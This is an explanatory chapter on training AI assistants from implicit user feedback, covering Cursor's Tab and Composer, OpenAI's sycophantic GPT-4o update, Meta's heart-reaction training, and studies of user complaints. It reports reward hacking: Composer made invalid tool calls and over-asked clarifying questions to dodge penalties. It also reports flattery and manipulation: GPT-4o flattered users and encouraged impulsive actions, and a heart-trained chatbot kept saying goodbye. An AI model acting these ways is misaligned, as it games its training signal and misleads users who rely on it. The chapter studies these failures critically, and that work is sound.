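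Another rule, that a clicked result is better than the one just below it, seemed even more accurate at 84%, but it mostly confirms the order Google had already chosen. Even a person who always clicked the first result would have scored 62% by this rule. When the list was reversed, the rule's accuracy fell to 70%.

If the clinic's assistant offers three drafts in a list and the receptionist sends the third, that is fairly good evidence that she preferred it to the first two. Sending the first is weaker evidence of a preference, because she may not have read the others.

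### Suggestions that programmers accept or ignore

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts what a programmer will do next. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains it on users' reactions:

1. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model predicts her next change to the code. It handles over 400 million such requests a day.
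2. The model either shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
3. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignores it and carries on.
4. A program converts her reaction into a reward, and training makes actions with high rewards more likely.
5. Cursor releases the updated model and collects new reactions for the next round. This takes one and a half to two hours.

The speed matters because the training formula assumes the suggestions came from the model being updated. Reactions to last month's model can't show how programmers will respond to suggestions that only the new model makes.

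In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At a 10% chance the average is −0.15, and the model does better by showing nothing. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. If the clinic wanted to see only drafts that a nurse had at least a 60% chance of accepting, it could use rewards of 0.4 and −0.6.

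Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion. Otherwise the model could earn a high reward by suggesting little more than closing brackets.

A developer could instead add a filter without changing the model. Jain cites a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion when the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to train the main model, which already draws on far more information about the code than 11 features can describe.

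The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 25 of 79 from the new one and reject 54 instead of 75. The benefit was therefore fewer interruptions. These are Cursor's own figures, and Jain does not explain how the company compared the two models. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

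### An agent that learns from its users

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands by itself. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor had extended live training to it. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding projects, but a simulation reproduces the computer much better than it reproduces the person using it.

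Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results aren't significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor measured the effect in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether the user accepts it, because the user has had time to find faults, although an edit may also stay because nobody has looked at it again.

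Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so those examples could not earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor now keeps these examples and treats them as failures.

In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but the reward had no point at which asking scored worse than editing, so Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed this while monitoring and changed the reward.

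Both problems arose because doing nothing was too safe. Tab's model also earns zero for silence, but it misses a positive reward if it stays silent when a suggestion has a good chance of being accepted. A clinic that rewarded its assistant for drafts that staff send unchanged would need a similar balance, or the assistant might pass every difficult message to the nurse.

The clinic would struggle to copy Cursor's system. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress, but the clinic produces only 2,000 drafts a week. If the phone line failed at nine in the morning, even a five-hour training cycle would not deliver a corrected assistant until about two in the afternoon. The receptionist could add a sentence about the failure to the assistant's instructions in a minute.

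Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to succeed by cheating in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they want. This is plausible for programmers, who can run the code, but less reassuring when users enjoy an answer that is bad for them.

### The flattering update of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday the 27th, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

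OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

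An invented example shows how this can happen. A patient writes that she feels well and has stopped taking her blood thinner. Reply A tells her to ring the doctor today, and reply B congratulates her on listening to her body. Suppose the main reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0, while a model of patients' ratings gives A 0 and B 3. If w is the weight on the ratings, the combined scores are:

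- for A, 2(1 − w)
- for B, 3w

With w at 0.1, A wins by 1.8 to 0.3. Once w exceeds 0.4, B wins, although neither reward model has changed.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Hired annotators do not seem to prefer flattery in general, but they judge answers written to other people, while a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may be rating praise of herself.

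The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users, which it now calls the wrong decision. The A/B test was also a weak check because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the signal it had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to please users at the cost of good advice could therefore still do well on it.

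### Training on "love" reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. Meta then ran an experiment that changed only the weight given to the users' reactions.

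The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. This doesn't show that more hearts would make people stay, since people who already like the chatbot are more likely both to add hearts and to return.

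Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, but the reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts users gave. The team then trained three new versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million user messages.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
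|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the largest increase was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a margin of error from 0.7% to about 19%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although Meta assigned versions by user.

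The word "bye" became more common because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely to get a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, especially when a user's message was unclear. Both versions that learned from hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Such an assistant would be dangerous at the clinic, where it might say a cheerful goodbye instead of asking about the patient's symptoms.

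Han and colleagues found that the main change was a warmer tone, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also penalised some justified refusals, because people rarely add a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

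According to the paper's introduction, hearts increased by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. The team considers the lower weight a healthier balance. It also suggests rewarding hearts only when an answer is helpful, instead of adding the scores together. A very warm tone could then no longer make up for an unhelpful answer.

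### Complaints and rephrased requests

Reactions such as hearts are rare, but people often respond to a bad answer in their next message. If a patient asks when her scan is and the assistant gives her directions to the hospital, she may rephrase the question, object that this wasn't what she asked, or ask for the missing detail. If the assistant gives the wrong day, she might correct it. Developers can search stored conversations for such messages.

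Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from a free service whose users shared their conversations in return for access. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

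This feedback was hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, users often praised the model for going along with a harmful request to encourage it to continue, so rewarding every praised answer would train the model to comply with harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints help in training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint included or from the original request alone, and fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on each set. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, using the complaints raised the score in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex, it lowered the score in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues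 suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that such feedback is of little use. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. For example, it changed a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes all accounts. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of simulated feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

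| What the feedback revealed | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to correct it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a plain "that's wrong" helped, and a correction helped about three times as much. Feedback also helped the smaller model much more, which missed more of the errors on its own.

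With complaints from real conversations, the share of problems solved rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable because an AI judge decided whether each new answer had dealt with the complaint, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a person (kappa = 0.24). The test also favours a model that has read the complaint.

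Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that earlier studies missed the benefit of feedback because AI judges overlook it. In real conversations where only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, a judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The judge tended to miss errors that a model couldn't fix without help, and the team believes that it favoured improvements in style. Liu and colleagues also used automatic judges, so their results may understate the value of complaints. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revised answers and trained no model, so they haven't shown that the losses on WildBench were due to measurement error.

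Complaints can also reflect one person's preferences. Gemini classified only 48% of the real complaints as applying to everyone who made the same request. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the first answer wasn't wrong. The clinic wouldn't want to send all its patients large-print letters just because one of them asked for large print.

Most datasets built from such conversations attach a single signal to a whole message, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a more precise method. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The method calculates how probable each word of the answer was before and after the model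 sees the objection:

adjustment = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 60% to 10%, the adjustment is −1.8, and training makes that word less likely in this position. The probability of "YES" stays the same or rises, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

The team trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of chat quality but lost 1.2 on mathematics and programming, and the other two models changed little. The method needs no separate program to detect complaints, but it depends on the model interpreting them sensibly. If a patient wrongly insists that her dose is 50 milligrams and the model changes its answer to agree, training would teach it to give that dose in its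 first answer.

### Making the signals more reliable

One remedy is to wait for a later outcome. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The clinic could check whether patients arrived on the right day, or whether they asked the same question again within a week. A pleasant tone alone is less likely to produce good later outcomes, but waiting for them slows learning. They also have many causes, such as a late bus that makes a patient miss her appointment. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as continued use are much harder to model than heart reactions.

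Random variation can remove the effect of position. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, make small changes to the order of search results, and prove that under reasonable assumptions the resulting preferences no longer depend on position. The clinic could do the same with two drafts by showing each one first half of the time. Suppose draft A is better by 0.5 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and being first is worth 1.5 points. The receptionist then chooses A with probability:

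- σ(0.5 + 1.5) = 88% when A comes first
- σ(0.5 − 1.5) = 27% when A comes second

If B always came first, A would look much worse. With random order, A wins about 57% of the time, which correctly shows that it is the better draft. Random variation can also help a system like Tab learn that it has been showing too few suggestions, since users can't accept suggestions they never see. The clinic should vary only the order or wording of acceptable drafts, never a dose.

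Tests before release are useful only if they measure something other than the signal used in training. Cursor tests for lost programming ability. OpenAI has added tests for flattery to its release process and decided that behaviour problems can block a release even when A/B tests look good. The clinic could keep a fixed set of messages in which the patient is mistaken, and have a doctor check the new assistant's answers before each release.

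The clinic would also need a small sample of explicit judgements to learn what its implicit signals mean, just as Joachims and colleagues compared clicks with judges' assessments. Suppose a doctor checks 100 booking replies and 100 medicine replies that staff sent unchanged, and finds that 97 of the booking replies were good but only 80 of the medicine replies. The clinic could then count a booking reply as approved when staff send it unchanged, and keep asking a doctor about medicine replies. It would have to repeat the check after each major update, because staff may read drafts less carefully as the assistant improves.

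### Consent and privacy

Implicit signals require no effort from users, who can provide them without knowing it. The most informative signals can also be the most intrusive. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, a reward model that used mouse movements and webcam-tracked eye positions from 59 paid workers predicted their preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% from the text alone. Few patients would accept webcam eye tracking in return for slightly better letters.

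A model trained on conversations may also later reveal what somebody wrote. Liu and colleagues raise this concern and ask that others use their method only for research. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for their conversations, but a patient who asks about her scan a second time only wants an answer. The clinic should therefore ask her permission before it trains on her messages, and give her the same care if she refuses. Patients who agree may also differ from those who refuse. For example, if frightened patients refuse more often, the assistant will learn least about how to write to them.
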